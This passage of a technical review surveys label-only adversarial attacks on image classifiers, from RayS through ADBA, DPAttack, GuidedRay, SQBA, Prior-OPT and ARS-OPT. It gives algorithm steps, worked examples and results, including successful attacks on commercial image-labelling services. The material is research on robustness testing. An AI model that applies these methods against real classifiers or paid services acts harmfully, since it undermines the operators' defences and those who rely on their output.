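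DACES had no such lead on small images. On CIFAR-100, HopSkipJump had the lowest score on three of the four models, and on ResNet-50 its score was about a quarter of DACES's. Images of 32 by 32 pixels have only 3,072 values, so reducing the search space helps less, and Duwe and colleagues did not reduce it for CIFAR-100.

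## 2020–2026: attacks that choose only a plus or minus for each pixel

Researchers designed most of the attacks above to minimise Euclidean distance. Under the maximum norm, only the largest change counts. An attacker with a limit of 0.05 may change every value in the image by 0.05, and changing some of them by less does not reduce the distance. From 2020, this led to a separate family of attacks that choose only whether to move each value up or down.

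### Why signs are enough

Suppose small changes δ₁, …, δ_d to an image's pixel values push the classifier towards a mistake by w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. If no change may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when each δᵢ is +ε where wᵢ is positive and −ε where wᵢ is negative. The attacker can therefore restrict the search to directions in {−1, +1}^d. FGSM changes the image in this way, taking the signs from the model's gradient.

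Neural networks are not linear, so the restriction is only an approximation. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, justified it by citing FGSM and an earlier finding that stronger gradient attacks also end mostly at such corner points.

Sign directions also use more of the permitted change. Among 150,528 random Gaussian values, the largest is usually about 4.6 times the typical one. If the largest change is limited to 0.05, a Gaussian direction therefore changes a typical value by only about 0.011, whereas a sign direction changes every value by 0.05.

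The same sign direction looks poor in the Euclidean norm. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.05 gives a Euclidean distortion of 19.4, more than six times the limit of 3.0 in the Sign-OPT experiments. Sign-based attacks therefore need maximum-norm baselines. OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump have maximum-norm versions, which Boundary Attack lacks, but Chen and Gu pointed out that the three attacks had not been optimised for that norm by their developers.

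### RayS: flipping blocks of signs

Even with only two choices per value, there are 2^d directions. RayS searches them greedily. It starts with a plus sign for every value and no known boundary distance, then repeats these steps:

1. Flip all the signs in one block of the current best direction.
2. Query the point along the new direction at the best distance found so far. If the label is correct, discard the new direction.
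3. If the label is wrong, run a binary search to find the new boundary distance, and keep the direction if the distance is smaller.
4. Move to the next block. After the last one, cut the list into twice as many blocks and start again.

The first block is the whole list, followed by two halves, four quarters and so on. Chen and Gu started with large blocks because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so many of them need the same sign.

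Take an image with eight grey pixels, all at 0.5. Write c₁ to c₈ for the changes to them, and suppose the classifier makes a mistake once

2c₁ + 3c₂ + c₃ − 2c₄ − 4c₅ − 2c₆ − 3c₇ + c₈ ≥ 1.44.

With all eight signs negative, a change of size r makes the left side 4r, so the boundary is at r = 0.36. RayS then flips pixels 1–4 to plus and queries this direction at 0.36. The left side is now 12r, or 4.32, so the label is wrong and a binary search finds the new boundary at 0.12. Next it flips pixels 5–8, which makes the left side negative. The label is correct, and RayS rejects the flip after one query. These are the flips it keeps:

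| Block size | Pixels flipped | Signs afterwards | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1–8 | − − − − − − − − | 0.360 |
| 4 | 1–4 | + + + + − − − − | 0.120 |
| 2 | 3–4 | + + − − − − − − | 0.103 |
| 1 | 3 | + + + − − − − − | 0.090 |
| 1 | 8 | + + + − − − − + | 0.080 |

The final signs match those of the eight coefficients, so no direction does better. RayS tried 15 flips and kept five. If each binary search takes ten queries, RayS uses about 65 queries in total, while running a binary search on every flip would take 150.

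Sign-OPT uses a similar one-query test but averages 200 results into a gradient estimate before it moves, whereas RayS acts on each result immediately. RayS also has no step size or other setting to tune, apart from the query budget.

On a real network, the greedy search can stop at a direction that is not the best. Chen and Gu proved only that, with enough queries, it reaches a direction that no single sign flip can improve. Normal query budgets are too small for even that guarantee to apply. The levels up to 4,096 blocks contain 8,191 flips, and each flip takes at least one query. With 10,000 queries on a 224 by 224 colour image, RayS therefore never reaches blocks smaller than about 18 values.

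### RayS against OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump

Chen and Gu ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, with up to 10,000 queries per image. They ran each baseline with the settings from its original paper. The maximum-norm limits were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. The table gives success rates, with the mean number of queries for successful runs in brackets.

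| | OPT | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.9% (3,261) | 62.8% (3,784) | 91.2% (162) | 100% (107) |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.0% (2,253) | 60.1% (2,601) | 99.7% (1,022) | 99.8% (793) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 14.2% (1,345) | 36.0% (3,104) | 19.9% (750) | 99.8% (574) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 21.9% (2,376) | 39.9% (2,625) | 23.7% (652) | 98.9% (748) |

The query counts leave out failed runs, so HopSkipJump's lower mean on Inception-v3 comes from the quarter of images that were easiest to attack. On CIFAR-10, where both attacks succeeded almost every time, the counts can be compared directly, and RayS needed about a fifth fewer queries.

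OPT's result is hard to attribute to chance or poor tuning. OPT uses more than 200 queries per update, so a budget of 10,000 allows fewer than 50 updates. A second team, whose ADBA attack is described below, later ran OPT and RayS on six ImageNet models with the same budget and limit. Across the ten model-and-dataset pairings in the two papers, OPT's highest success rate was 31.0% and RayS's lowest was 98.8%. This is good evidence for dropping OPT from untargeted maximum-norm comparisons with budgets of this size.

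HopSkipJump also does badly on ImageNet under the maximum norm, although the reason is less clear. In tests by Liu and colleagues on ResNet-50, it succeeded on 20.5% of images with 500 queries and 21.0% with 5,000, whereas in the Euclidean experiments it kept improving over that range. Its maximum-norm version may get stuck on large images, or the available code may handle them badly, but none of these papers investigates the cause.

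### RayS as a test of defences

RayS also exposed weaknesses in defences that had looked strong against attacks with full access to the model. Chen and Gu attacked five defended CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 images and up to 40,000 queries per image. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. They mainly compared RayS with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a small FGSM-like step, here 100 times. They ran PGD with its usual loss function and one based on the margin between classes.

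| Defence | PGD | PGD, margin loss | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 76.8% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 71.6% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 66.6% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 70.0% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 46.9% |

RayS came within four percentage points of the gradient attacks on the first two defences, but on the other three it cut robust accuracy by 10 to 22 points more than the better gradient attack did. Those three had higher reported robustness than the first two but were the weakest under RayS.

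Chen and Gu suggest that a loss function can be a poor guide to how close an image is to being misclassified, while the boundary distance measures this directly. This argument applies to every ray-search attack, not only RayS, because they all use that distance. But HopSkipJump left robust accuracy at 66% or more on all five models, so RayS is a much better label-only test than HopSkipJump for maximum-norm defences.

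SignFlip, another sign-based attack from the same year, repeatedly shrinks the change by projection and then flips the signs of a few randomly chosen values, according to *RobustBlack* (2024). Chen et al. (2020), in *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*, reported large gains over earlier label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The RayS, ADBA, DPAttack and GuidedRay papers don't include SignFlip among their baselines, so their results aren't a reason to drop it.

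### ADBA: comparing directions without measuring them

When a flip passes its one-query check, RayS spends about ten more queries locating the boundary. Wang, Zuo and colleagues, who later developed TtBA, avoid most of these queries in *ADBA* (2024). They observed that an attacker can tell which of two directions is better without knowing either distance to the boundary exactly. The attacker only needs to find one distance at which the first direction gives a wrong label and the second gives a correct one, which shows that the first is better.

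ADBA flips two neighbouring blocks separately, which gives two candidate directions. If the current best distance is 0.36 and the candidates' true boundary distances are 0.12 and 0.30, both give a wrong label at 0.36, so ADBA halves the distance. At 0.18 only the first gives a wrong label, so ADBA keeps the first after four queries in total. It records 0.18 as that candidate's distance, although the boundary is at 0.12. RayS would use about 11 queries on the first candidate alone.

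If both candidates fail at the current best distance, ADBA discards them after two queries. If only one succeeds, ADBA adopts it immediately. This can replace a good direction with a worse one, because the old direction's true distance may be well below its recorded distance. Wang and colleagues found that checking for this doubled the queries and brought little improvement.

A variant, ADBA-md, sets the test distance at the median of the likely boundary distances, where the test is most likely to separate the two candidates. If a is the probability that a candidate's boundary lies within the test distance, and the two candidates are independent, the test separates them with probability 2a(1 − a). This is highest, at one half, when a is one half, so separation at the median takes two attempts on average, or four queries. The curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to measured boundary distances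 puts the first median at about 73% of the current best distance rather than halfway.

ADBA-md used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round, and plain ADBA used 4.3 to 4.8. These averages include rounds that ended after two queries because both candidates had failed, so they are an imperfect test of the four-query prediction. ADBA-md used 6% to 20% fewer queries in total.

Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images per model, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. Mean queries for successful runs are in brackets.

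| | OPT | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA-md |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 25.1% | 42.5% | 29.5% | 100% (470) | 100% (198) |
| ResNet-50 | 9.2% | 22.5% | 12.7% | 98.8% (1,244) | 99.5% (686) |
| Inception-v3 | 18.1% | 35.0% | 21.9% | 98.8% (672) | 99.8% (377) |
| ViT-B/32 | 16.2% | 30.8% | 18.8% | 98.8% (1,005) | 99.7% (629) |
| DenseNet-161 | 12.9% | 25.2% | 16.1% | 99.1% (734) | 99.7% (458) |
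| EfficientNet-B0 | 10.8% | 17.6% | 13.9% | 99.8% (670) | 99.8% (311) |

RayS and ADBA-md both succeeded almost every time, so their query counts are comparable. ADBA-md needed 42% to 63% as many queries as RayS. The RayS entry for DenseNet-161 looks like a copying error, because its mean and median (733.6 and 358) are exactly those for HopSkipJump on Inception-v3. Even without that model, ADBA-md needed substantially fewer queries than RayS.

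RayS needed about twice as many queries on ResNet-50 in Wang and colleagues' test as in Chen and Gu's, where its mean was 574. Wang and colleagues used the latest weights available for each model, while Chen and Gu attacked a ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy, so the two networks may have had different weights.

A separate test supports ADBA's lead over RayS on ordinary models. When Liu and colleagues ran both on ResNet-50, ADBA succeeded on 49.5% of images within 100 queries and RayS on 25.0%. By 5,000 queries, both succeeded on every image. On adversarially trained models, their success rates at 1,000 queries were almost equal, with 45.0% for ADBA and 44.5% for RayS on ImageNet, and 20.0% and 20.5% on CIFAR-10. ADBA's successful runs still needed fewer queries, averaging 143 against 189 for RayS on ImageNet and 211 against 290 on CIFAR-10. ADBA can therefore replace RayS as the speed baseline,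 although the evidence for adversarially trained models is weaker because it comes from 200 images per dataset and most of those runs failed.

### DPAttack: a better start and blocks that fit it

RayS and ADBA both start with a plus sign for every value, which amounts to brightening the whole image. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced DPAttack, which builds a starting direction from the image's own frequencies without using any queries:

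1. Cut the image into small square blocks, for example of 8 by 8 pixels, and apply the discrete cosine transform to each, as JPEG does.
2. For each frequency, measure how much its strength varies from block to block.
3. Draw random noise with the same variation at each frequency and convert it back to pixels.
4. Keep only the sign of each value.

On ResNet-50, the boundary was on average 0.078 away in DPAttack's starting direction, compared with 0.518 in RayS's and 0.363 for Gaussian noise. With a limit of 0.05, DPAttack's search starts on average only 0.028 above the limit.

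Liu and colleagues chose this noise because they expected a model to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. Their measurements only partly support this. For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the two colour channels. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel to which the models were most sensitive. The start still works well on ResNet-50, so their explanation is probably incomplete.

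DPAttack also compares this start with a second one, made from coloured squares, and keeps whichever is closer to the boundary. It then searches in pairs, much as ADBA does, but with different blocks. The starting noise contains runs of neighbouring values with the same sign, and DPAttack tries all the runs whole before splitting any of them. If the eight-pixel search began at + + + − − − − +, the runs would be pixels 1–3, 4–7 and 8. RayS's pairs would put pixels 3 and 4 in one block even though their signs differ.

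Grouping values that need different treatment wastes queries because their effects cancel. In the worked example, flipping pixels 3 and 4 together helped at pixel 4 but hurt at pixel 3, so RayS had to flip pixel 3 back later. Treating each run as a unit also makes the search smaller. For an ImageNet image with about 150,000 values, blocks of 4, 8 and 16 pixels give roughly 20,000, 11,000 and 6,000 runs.

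#### The link to the one-step gradient attack

RayS never computes a gradient, but Liu and colleagues argue that its flips gradually recover the signs that FGSM would use. Let L be the model's loss, ∇L its gradient, and d̂ the direction that RayS finally returns. Their theorem says that

sign(∇L) · d̂ ≥ (‖∇L‖₁ / G) · (1 − ϖ).

The left side is the number of values where the two sets of signs agree minus the number where they disagree. ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and G is an upper bound on those values. At each level, RayS may choose a block with less influence on the loss than the best one available. ϖ is the sum of these shortfalls divided by ‖∇L‖₁.

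The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The loss is smooth enough for a linear approximation to hold near the image.
- Flipping a block changes the loss by at most a fixed constant times the block's size.
- The decision boundary is locally flat, and only the correct class and its nearest rival have appreciable probability.
- At every level, RayS chooses a block whose influence is close to the largest available.

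Much depends on the last assumption, that the greedy search works well. RayS cannot check this, because the loss cannot be determined from labels.

Even with ϖ = 0, the guarantee can be weak. Every sign must match if all the gradient's components are equally large, because the right side is then d. But if the average component is a twentieth of the largest, the theorem guarantees only that 52.5% of the signs match, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. The claim that RayS "can asymptotically match" FGSM is therefore stronger than the theorem supports for realistic gradients.

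The experiments are better evidence. Liu and colleagues tracked the similarity between the search direction and the true gradient signs on 1,000 ImageNet images. The similarity rose steadily for RayS and faster for DPAttack. They also cite an earlier result that recovering only the top 20–30% of the signs can give success rates above 70%.

Further theorems show that DPAttack's blocks recover the signs faster than equal blocks do if the gradient's signs form coherent patches. That assumption seems to fit worst for the largest gradient components, which matter most. Liu and colleagues also found that, among the largest 2% of components, the average same-sign patch was only about one value long in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers.

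#### Results at low budgets

Liu and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet images and a perturbation limit of 0.05. They ran one version of DPAttack with a fixed block size, picked because it had the best average success rate, and another that chose a block size for each image. Choosing the size took about 15 queries on ordinary models.

| Queries | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed | DPAttack, chosen per image |
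|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 37.0% | – |
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 65 more images than ADBA, a difference far too large to be due to chance. With 500, the difference was nine images, and with 5,000 there was none. At that budget, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack can no longer be distinguished by success rate, but they still differ in how many queries they use. RayS needed 522 queries on average, ADBA 249, and DPAttack 222 with a fixed block size or 180 with one chosen per image. TtBA, which was designed around Euclidean geometry, succeeded on only 67.5% of images with 5,000 queries.

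DPAttack's start helps early in the attack, and its blocks help later. In a test on ViT-B/32, replacing the blocks with equal ones changed the success rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points up to 100 queries, so the early lead came from the start. At 300 queries, the same replacement lowered the success rate by 11 points.

At 500 queries, the new start helped little without the pattern-preserving blocks. With ADBA's search, it succeeded on 77.0% of images, compared with 75.5% for the plain all-plus start. On an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, it did worse than the all-plus start, with 37.0% against 45.0%. Adding the blocks raised the new start's success rates to 85.5% and 50.5%, respectively.

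Liu and colleagues also tested the attacks on four commercial image-labelling services. At a limit of 0.05, the version of DPAttack that chose its block size per image succeeded on 100% of images on Imagga and Google, 90% on Baidu and 75% on Tencent. ADBA's rates, in the same order, were 83%, 53%, 65% and 33%. DPAttack's median was 21 to 23 queries, so charging for queries or limiting their rate barely hinders an attacker.

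DPAttack is untargeted. Liu and colleagues say that its frequency-based starting point lacks phase information, which roughly describes where the image's patterns are and might steer the attack towards a particular class.

### GuidedRay: finding a direction that reaches the target

An untargeted attack can start by brightening the whole image, but most sign directions never reach a chosen target class at any distance. Yuan and colleagues reported in September 2026 that RayS, given 10,000 queries to find any direction that reached the target, succeeded for 41.6% of images on CIFAR-10, 13.5% on CIFAR-100 and none on ImageNet.

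An obvious way for the attacker to choose a direction is to subtract the original image from an image of the target class and keep only the sign of each difference. This discards the sizes of the differences, so the target image no longer lies on the resulting line, and the line may miss the target class entirely.

Yuan and colleagues tested how often such a line reaches the target by checking 200 distances along each direction, using 5,000 images per dataset. Directions from target-class images reached the target more often than those from other images, but most still failed. The success rates were 10.1% and 0.5% on ImageNet, 11.9% and 3.6% on CIFAR-100, and 38.7% and 21.5% on CIFAR-10.

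GuidedRay therefore generates many directions. It takes the target-class image and randomly adds noise to it, rotates it, crops it or changes its colours, then converts the result to signs. It tests each direction with one query, at a distance equal to the root-mean-square difference between the altered image and the original. If the model returns the target label, GuidedRay accepts the direction, measures its boundary distance and switches to RayS's block flips. Otherwise it tries another direction. The alterations must vary because when one direction fails, nearly identical ones tend to fail too.

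Yuan and colleagues' figures for this one-query test seem to conflict. They report that the test accepted 47.2% of directions taken from unaltered target-class images on ImageNet, but only 10.1% passed a scan of 200 distances. A direction that reaches the target at one distance should also pass the scan. Yuan and colleagues don't explain the difference, but perhaps only the scan kept pixel values within the valid range.

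The main experiment tested targeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with a maximum-norm limit of 0.03 on the two CIFAR datasets and 0.2 on ImageNet. GuidedRay and all the baselines except RayS received one target-class image. Bounce, the strongest baseline on CIFAR, is a 2024 attack that estimates the boundary's normal by sampling, as HopSkipJump does.

| | Queries | HopSkipJump | Bounce | RayS | GuidedRay |
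|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 3.5% | 3.7% | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| | 1,000 | 8.7% | 10.8% | 14.1% | 31.3% |
| | 3,000 | 31.8% | 41.5% | 32.3% | 69.5% |
| | 5,000 | 51.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 2.3% |
| | 1,000 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| | 3,000 | 6.5% | 11.5% | 2.1% | 21.6% |
| | 5,000 | 16.6% | 26.1% | 3.0% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet | 500 | 15.0% | 12.8% | 0% | 17.1% |
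| | 1,000 | 18.3% | 15.6% | 0% | 24.6% |
| | 3,000 | 25.5% | 22.7% | 0% | 35.6% |
| | 5,000 | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0% | 40.2% |

Tangent Attack did about as well as HopSkipJump, and Sign-OPT never exceeded 8%. GuidedRay was ahead throughout, though on ImageNet its lead over HopSkipJump at 5,000 queries was under five percentage points. The ImageNet limit of 0.2 is also very loose. It allows changes of 51 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so these results are weak evidence of how the attacks perform with changes that a person wouldn't notice.

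RayS does poorly in targeted attacks partly because it doesn't start from an image of the target class. Yuan and colleagues tested a version on CIFAR-100 that did, and it performed only modestly better than the original. They didn't report this test on ImageNet, where RayS had failed completely. HopSkipJump is therefore still a necessary baseline for targeted attacks, even though RayS clearly beat it in untargeted ones.

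The results support the view that finding a direction is the main obstacle. On ImageNet, GuidedRay found a usable direction for 42.0% of images within 10,000 queries and succeeded on 40.2% within 5,000, so it succeeded on nearly every image for which it found a usable direction. Giving it 30 target-class images instead of one raised its success rate at 5,000 queries to 77.4%. The later search still matters on smaller images, such as those in CIFAR-10, where success at 5,000 queries fell from 81.0% to 69.5% when Yuan and colleagues replaced RayS's orderly flips with random ones.

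None of these targeted attacks succeeded often against adversarially trained models. On two defended CIFAR-10 models, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images within 5,000 queries, and no baseline exceeded 1.3%.

In untargeted attacks, GuidedRay's extra work on initialization raises the success rate only slightly. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of images, RayS on 93.4% and HopSkipJump on 19.2%. The gain over RayS was 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Yuan and colleagues didn't test ADBA or DPAttack, the two faster successors to RayS, so their results don't establish GuidedRay as the best current choice for untargeted attacks.

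## 2024–2026: surrogate models and momentum

An attacker can compute a gradient on a surrogate without querying the attacked model. The gradient is a guess about which directions are useful for a particular image, whereas favoring low frequencies is a guess about images in general. The gradient can be misleading, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that attacks relying on transfer alone have no guarantee of success. The biased Boundary Attack had already mixed surrogate gradients into a random walk, with a weight set in advance. Later attacks use the returned labels to decide how much to rely on the surrogate.

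### SQBA: the surrogate first, boundary probes later

Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, designed SQBA for untargeted attacks with at most 1,000 queries. It works as follows:

1. Take the signs of the surrogate's gradient at the original image as a first direction, and use binary search to find a point near the attacked model's boundary.
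2. Compute surrogate gradients at several points on the line between the original and the current adversarial example. Try a small step along each, and keep the gradient that leaves the image misclassified and closest to the original.
3. Move along that gradient, then return to the boundary by binary search.
4. When the steps become very short, stop using the surrogate and estimate the direction with random probes, as HopSkipJump does.

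The attack needs several gradients because the one at the original image points almost straight along the line, so following it moves the image in or out but not sideways. Park and colleagues measured this on 500 images from each of two datasets. From about a fifth of the way along the line, the gradients were nearly at right angles to it, so SQBA uses only gradients from that point onward. Its formula assigns weights to the surrogate and the probes, but one weight is always 1 and the other 0, so the attack switches between the two and never blends them.

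The table gives success rates on 1,000 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. SQBA's surrogate was ResNet-18.

| Attacked model | Queries | Boundary Attack | Biased Boundary Attack | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | SQBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 11.4% | 2.2% | 65.5% |
| | 1,000 | 9.0% | 40.6% | 15.7% | 40.8% | 80.9% |
| EfficientNet-b3 | 100 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 33.8% |
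| | 1,000 | 3.4% | 21.6% | 7.3% | 24.6% | 55.2% |

Most of SQBA's successes came within the first 100 queries. Sign-OPT, at its usual setting of 200 directions, can't finish its first gradient estimate in that many queries. The distortion limit was also loose, at a tenth of the image's Euclidean length, or about 19 for a 224 by 224 colour image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5.

Much of the advantage seems to come from the starting point. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked ResNet-101 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Starting the biased Boundary Attack from an example made by running PGD on the surrogate raised its success rate at 1,000 queries from 47.6% to 89.8%. SQBA reached 78.7% with its own start and 88.5% with the PGD start, so the better start brought the older attack level with SQBA at that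 budget. By 10,000 queries SQBA was ahead again, with a mean distortion of 2.96 against 4.03 when both used the PGD start.

### A surrogate gradient for ray search

A ray-search attack needs the gradient of the boundary distance g, but a surrogate model ordinarily provides the gradient of a classification loss. The attacker can find the surrogate's boundary distance ĝ(θ) by binary search without querying the target model, but can't differentiate through the search.

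Ma and colleagues found a way round this. Let h(θ, λ) be the surrogate's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, measured at distance λ along direction θ. On the surrogate's boundary, h is zero. The implicit function theorem then gives

∇ĝ(θ) = −∇_θ h / (∂h/∂λ), with both derivatives taken at λ = ĝ(θ).

Suppose a slight turn of θ raises h by 0.02 at the old boundary distance, and h falls by 0.5 for each unit further out. The boundary in the new direction is then 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 units further away. Because the denominator is a single number, the attacker only needs ∇_θ h to find the direction in which ĝ rises fastest, and can compute it with one backward pass through the surrogate. The formula requires a smooth surrogate that classifies the original correctly and a non-zero slope of h where the line crosses the boundary.

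Targeted attacks are harder to handle, because a line that reaches the target class in the attacked model may never reach it in the surrogate. When it doesn't, Ma and colleagues substitute the class that the surrogate assigns one unit beyond the attacked model's boundary. If that is still the correct class, they use the first wrong class along the line instead. The resulting gradient may have little to do with the class the attacker wants.

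### Prior-OPT: measuring how much the surrogate is worth

Prior-OPT combines s surrogate gradients with q − s random directions. It makes all q vectors perpendicular to one another, starting with the surrogate gradients, so that similar surrogates don't count twice. The best estimate of ∇g from these vectors is its projection onto their span. Computing this projection exactly would require the slope of g along every vector, and each slope needs a binary search.

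Ma and colleagues tried two approximations that use fewer queries. Prior-Sign-OPT applies Sign-OPT's one-query test to every random direction and surrogate gradient, multiplies each by the resulting sign, and adds them up, so a surrogate gradient has no more weight than any one random direction, however good it is. Prior-OPT uses the one-query test only for the random directions and combines them into a single vector v. It then measures the slope of g along v and along each surrogate gradient by binary search, and weights each by its slope, so that an accurate surrogate dominates the estimate and a useless one gets a weight near zero.

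Ma and colleagues worked out how closely each estimate should match the true gradient. Let γ be the cosine of the angle between them, and let aᵢ be the cosine between the gradient and the i-th surrogate direction. For Prior-OPT, with A = a₁² + … + aₛ²,

E[γ²] = A + (1 − A) · (2(q − s − 1)/π + 1) / (d − s).

With s = 0, the same formula describes Sign-OPT.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, with 200 vectors and one surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, the estimate's typical cosine is about 0.029 for Sign-OPT, 0.036 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.104 for Prior-OPT. Prior-Sign-OPT gains little because it can't give the surrogate extra weight. Even with a perfect surrogate, its expected cosine would be only 1/√200, or about 0.07. For a 32 by 32 image, Ma and colleagues calculated that Prior-Sign-OPT beats Sign-OPT only when the surrogate's cosine is between about 0.014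 and 0.61.

These differences in accuracy affect the number of steps an attack needs. In *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) studied score-based attacks and showed that, for a smooth convex function, the number of steps needed to guarantee a given error is inversely proportional to the squared cosine. (This is Shuyu Cheng, who later worked on Prior-OPT, not the Cheng who led OPT and Sign-OPT.) Raising the cosine from 0.029 to 0.104 would cut that number about thirteenfold. They also showed that even a useless prior leaves the guaranteed rate no worse than that of random directions, though using a prior takes one extra query per step.

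Using a surrogate takes more queries when the target returns only labels. According to Ma and colleagues, Prior-OPT beats Sign-OPT roughly whenever A > 2s/(πd). With one surrogate and a 224 by 224 image, the cosine must exceed 0.002, which is the average for a random direction. But this condition compares estimates that use the same number of vectors, and it leaves out the binary-search queries. If each slope takes 20 queries, one Prior-OPT estimate needs 239, and Sign-OPT could test 39 more directions with the same number of queries. The surrogate's cosine then has to exceed about 0.013, which is still low but six times the published threshold.

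### When a surrogate helps

Ma and colleagues tested Prior-OPT on eight ImageNet models with 1,000 images each. These are the mean Euclidean distortions after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ConViT is a vision transformer with some built-in convolution-like behaviour.

| Attacked model | Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | Prior-OPT, ConViT | Prior-OPT, both |
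|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4.75 | 2.16 | – | – |
| ViT | 4.57 | 5.20 | 3.75 | 3.61 |
| GC ViT | 7.19 | 6.07 | 4.45 | 3.70 |
| Swin Transformer | 9.90 | 9.63 | 5.56 | 4.90 |

Using ResNet-50 as the surrogate more than halved the distortion on ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same design. It made almost no difference on Swin, and on ViT it increased the distortion, but only later in the attack. At 2,000 queries on ViT, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 had lower distortion than Sign-OPT (22.7 against 25.3), but by 5,000 its distortion was slightly higher. A mismatched surrogate may still provide a roughly correct direction when there is a lot of distortion to remove, but help little with the fine adjustments near the end. The binary searches use queries whether or not the surrogate helps.

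Adding surrogates partly protects against picking a bad one. With five, the distortion fell to 1.61 on ResNet-101 and 2.58 on Swin, though four had already reached 1.60 on ResNet-101.

The random directions are also necessary, because without them the attack can't make progress once the surrogate's gradient stops being useful. When Ma and colleagues removed them and ran targeted attacks on GC ViT with only a ResNet-50 gradient, the distortion was 53.42 after 2,000 queries and 53.39 after 20,000. Sign-OPT, which had no surrogate, got down to 13.19.

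In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT's more careful weighting often didn't help. On Inception-v4 at 20,000 queries with two surrogates, Prior-OPT's mean distortion was 17.98, worse than Sign-OPT's 16.28, while Prior-Sign-OPT reached 10.77. Ma and colleagues suggest that binary searches are a poor use of queries when the surrogates are inaccurate. The substituted target classes could well be one reason they were inaccurate. Prior-OPT also did worse than Sign-OPT in the maximum norm. On ViT at 10,000 queries, its mean distortion was 0.106 with two surrogates, compared with 0.064 for Sign-OPT.

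Defences create another mismatch between the surrogate and the target. Park and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with SQBA. At 1,000 queries it succeeded on 22.5% and 31.9% of images, only slightly more than HopSkipJump's 22.1% and 27.6%. They acknowledge that SQBA suffers when the surrogate's gradients differ from the target's. Ma and colleagues got better results against defended models, but they used adversarially trained surrogates, whereas a real attacker would have to guess which defence the target used.

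### ARS-OPT: looking ahead

Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT estimate a gradient, take a step and discard the estimate. In December 2025, Xu and colleagues introduced ARS-OPT, which keeps a running record of past estimates. They adapted this approach from Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard technique for speeding up gradient descent.

ARS-OPT tracks the current direction θ and a second vector m, which accumulates the past estimates. Both start from the same initial direction. At step t, the attack does the following:

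1. It mixes the two vectors into a look-ahead direction, θ̃ = (1 − w)θ + wm, with a weight w between 0 and 1.
2. At θ̃, it tests q random directions with one query each and adds them up with their signs, as Sign-OPT does. It scales the sum to length 1, calls it v, and measures the slope of g along v by binary search.
3. It uses this slope to make two gradient estimates, one for each vector, and updates both.

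For instance, if θ is (10, 2), m is (10, 6) and w is 0.25, the attack measures the slope at (10, 3). Earlier steps had been increasing the second coordinate, so the attack measures the slope a little further in that direction before taking the next step.

The two estimates point the same way and differ only in length. The first is

g₁ = (slope along v) · v,

which is the part of the true gradient that lies along v. On average it has the right direction but is far too short, by the factor c = (2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d. With 200 directions and a 224 by 224 image, c is about 1/1,180. The second estimate, g₂ = g₁/c, corrects the length, so it equals the true gradient on average. Any single g₂ is extremely noisy, but errors in different steps tend to cancel as m accumulates them. The updates are

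θ ← θ̃ − g₁/L̂ and m ← m − (ζ/w)g₂,

where L̂ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient of g can change, and ζ = c²/L̂ keeps the steps in m under control. Xu and colleagues derived these step sizes analytically, so ARS-OPT has no need of the line search in OPT and Sign-OPT. The attacker does have to choose L̂, though, and labels don't reveal it directly.

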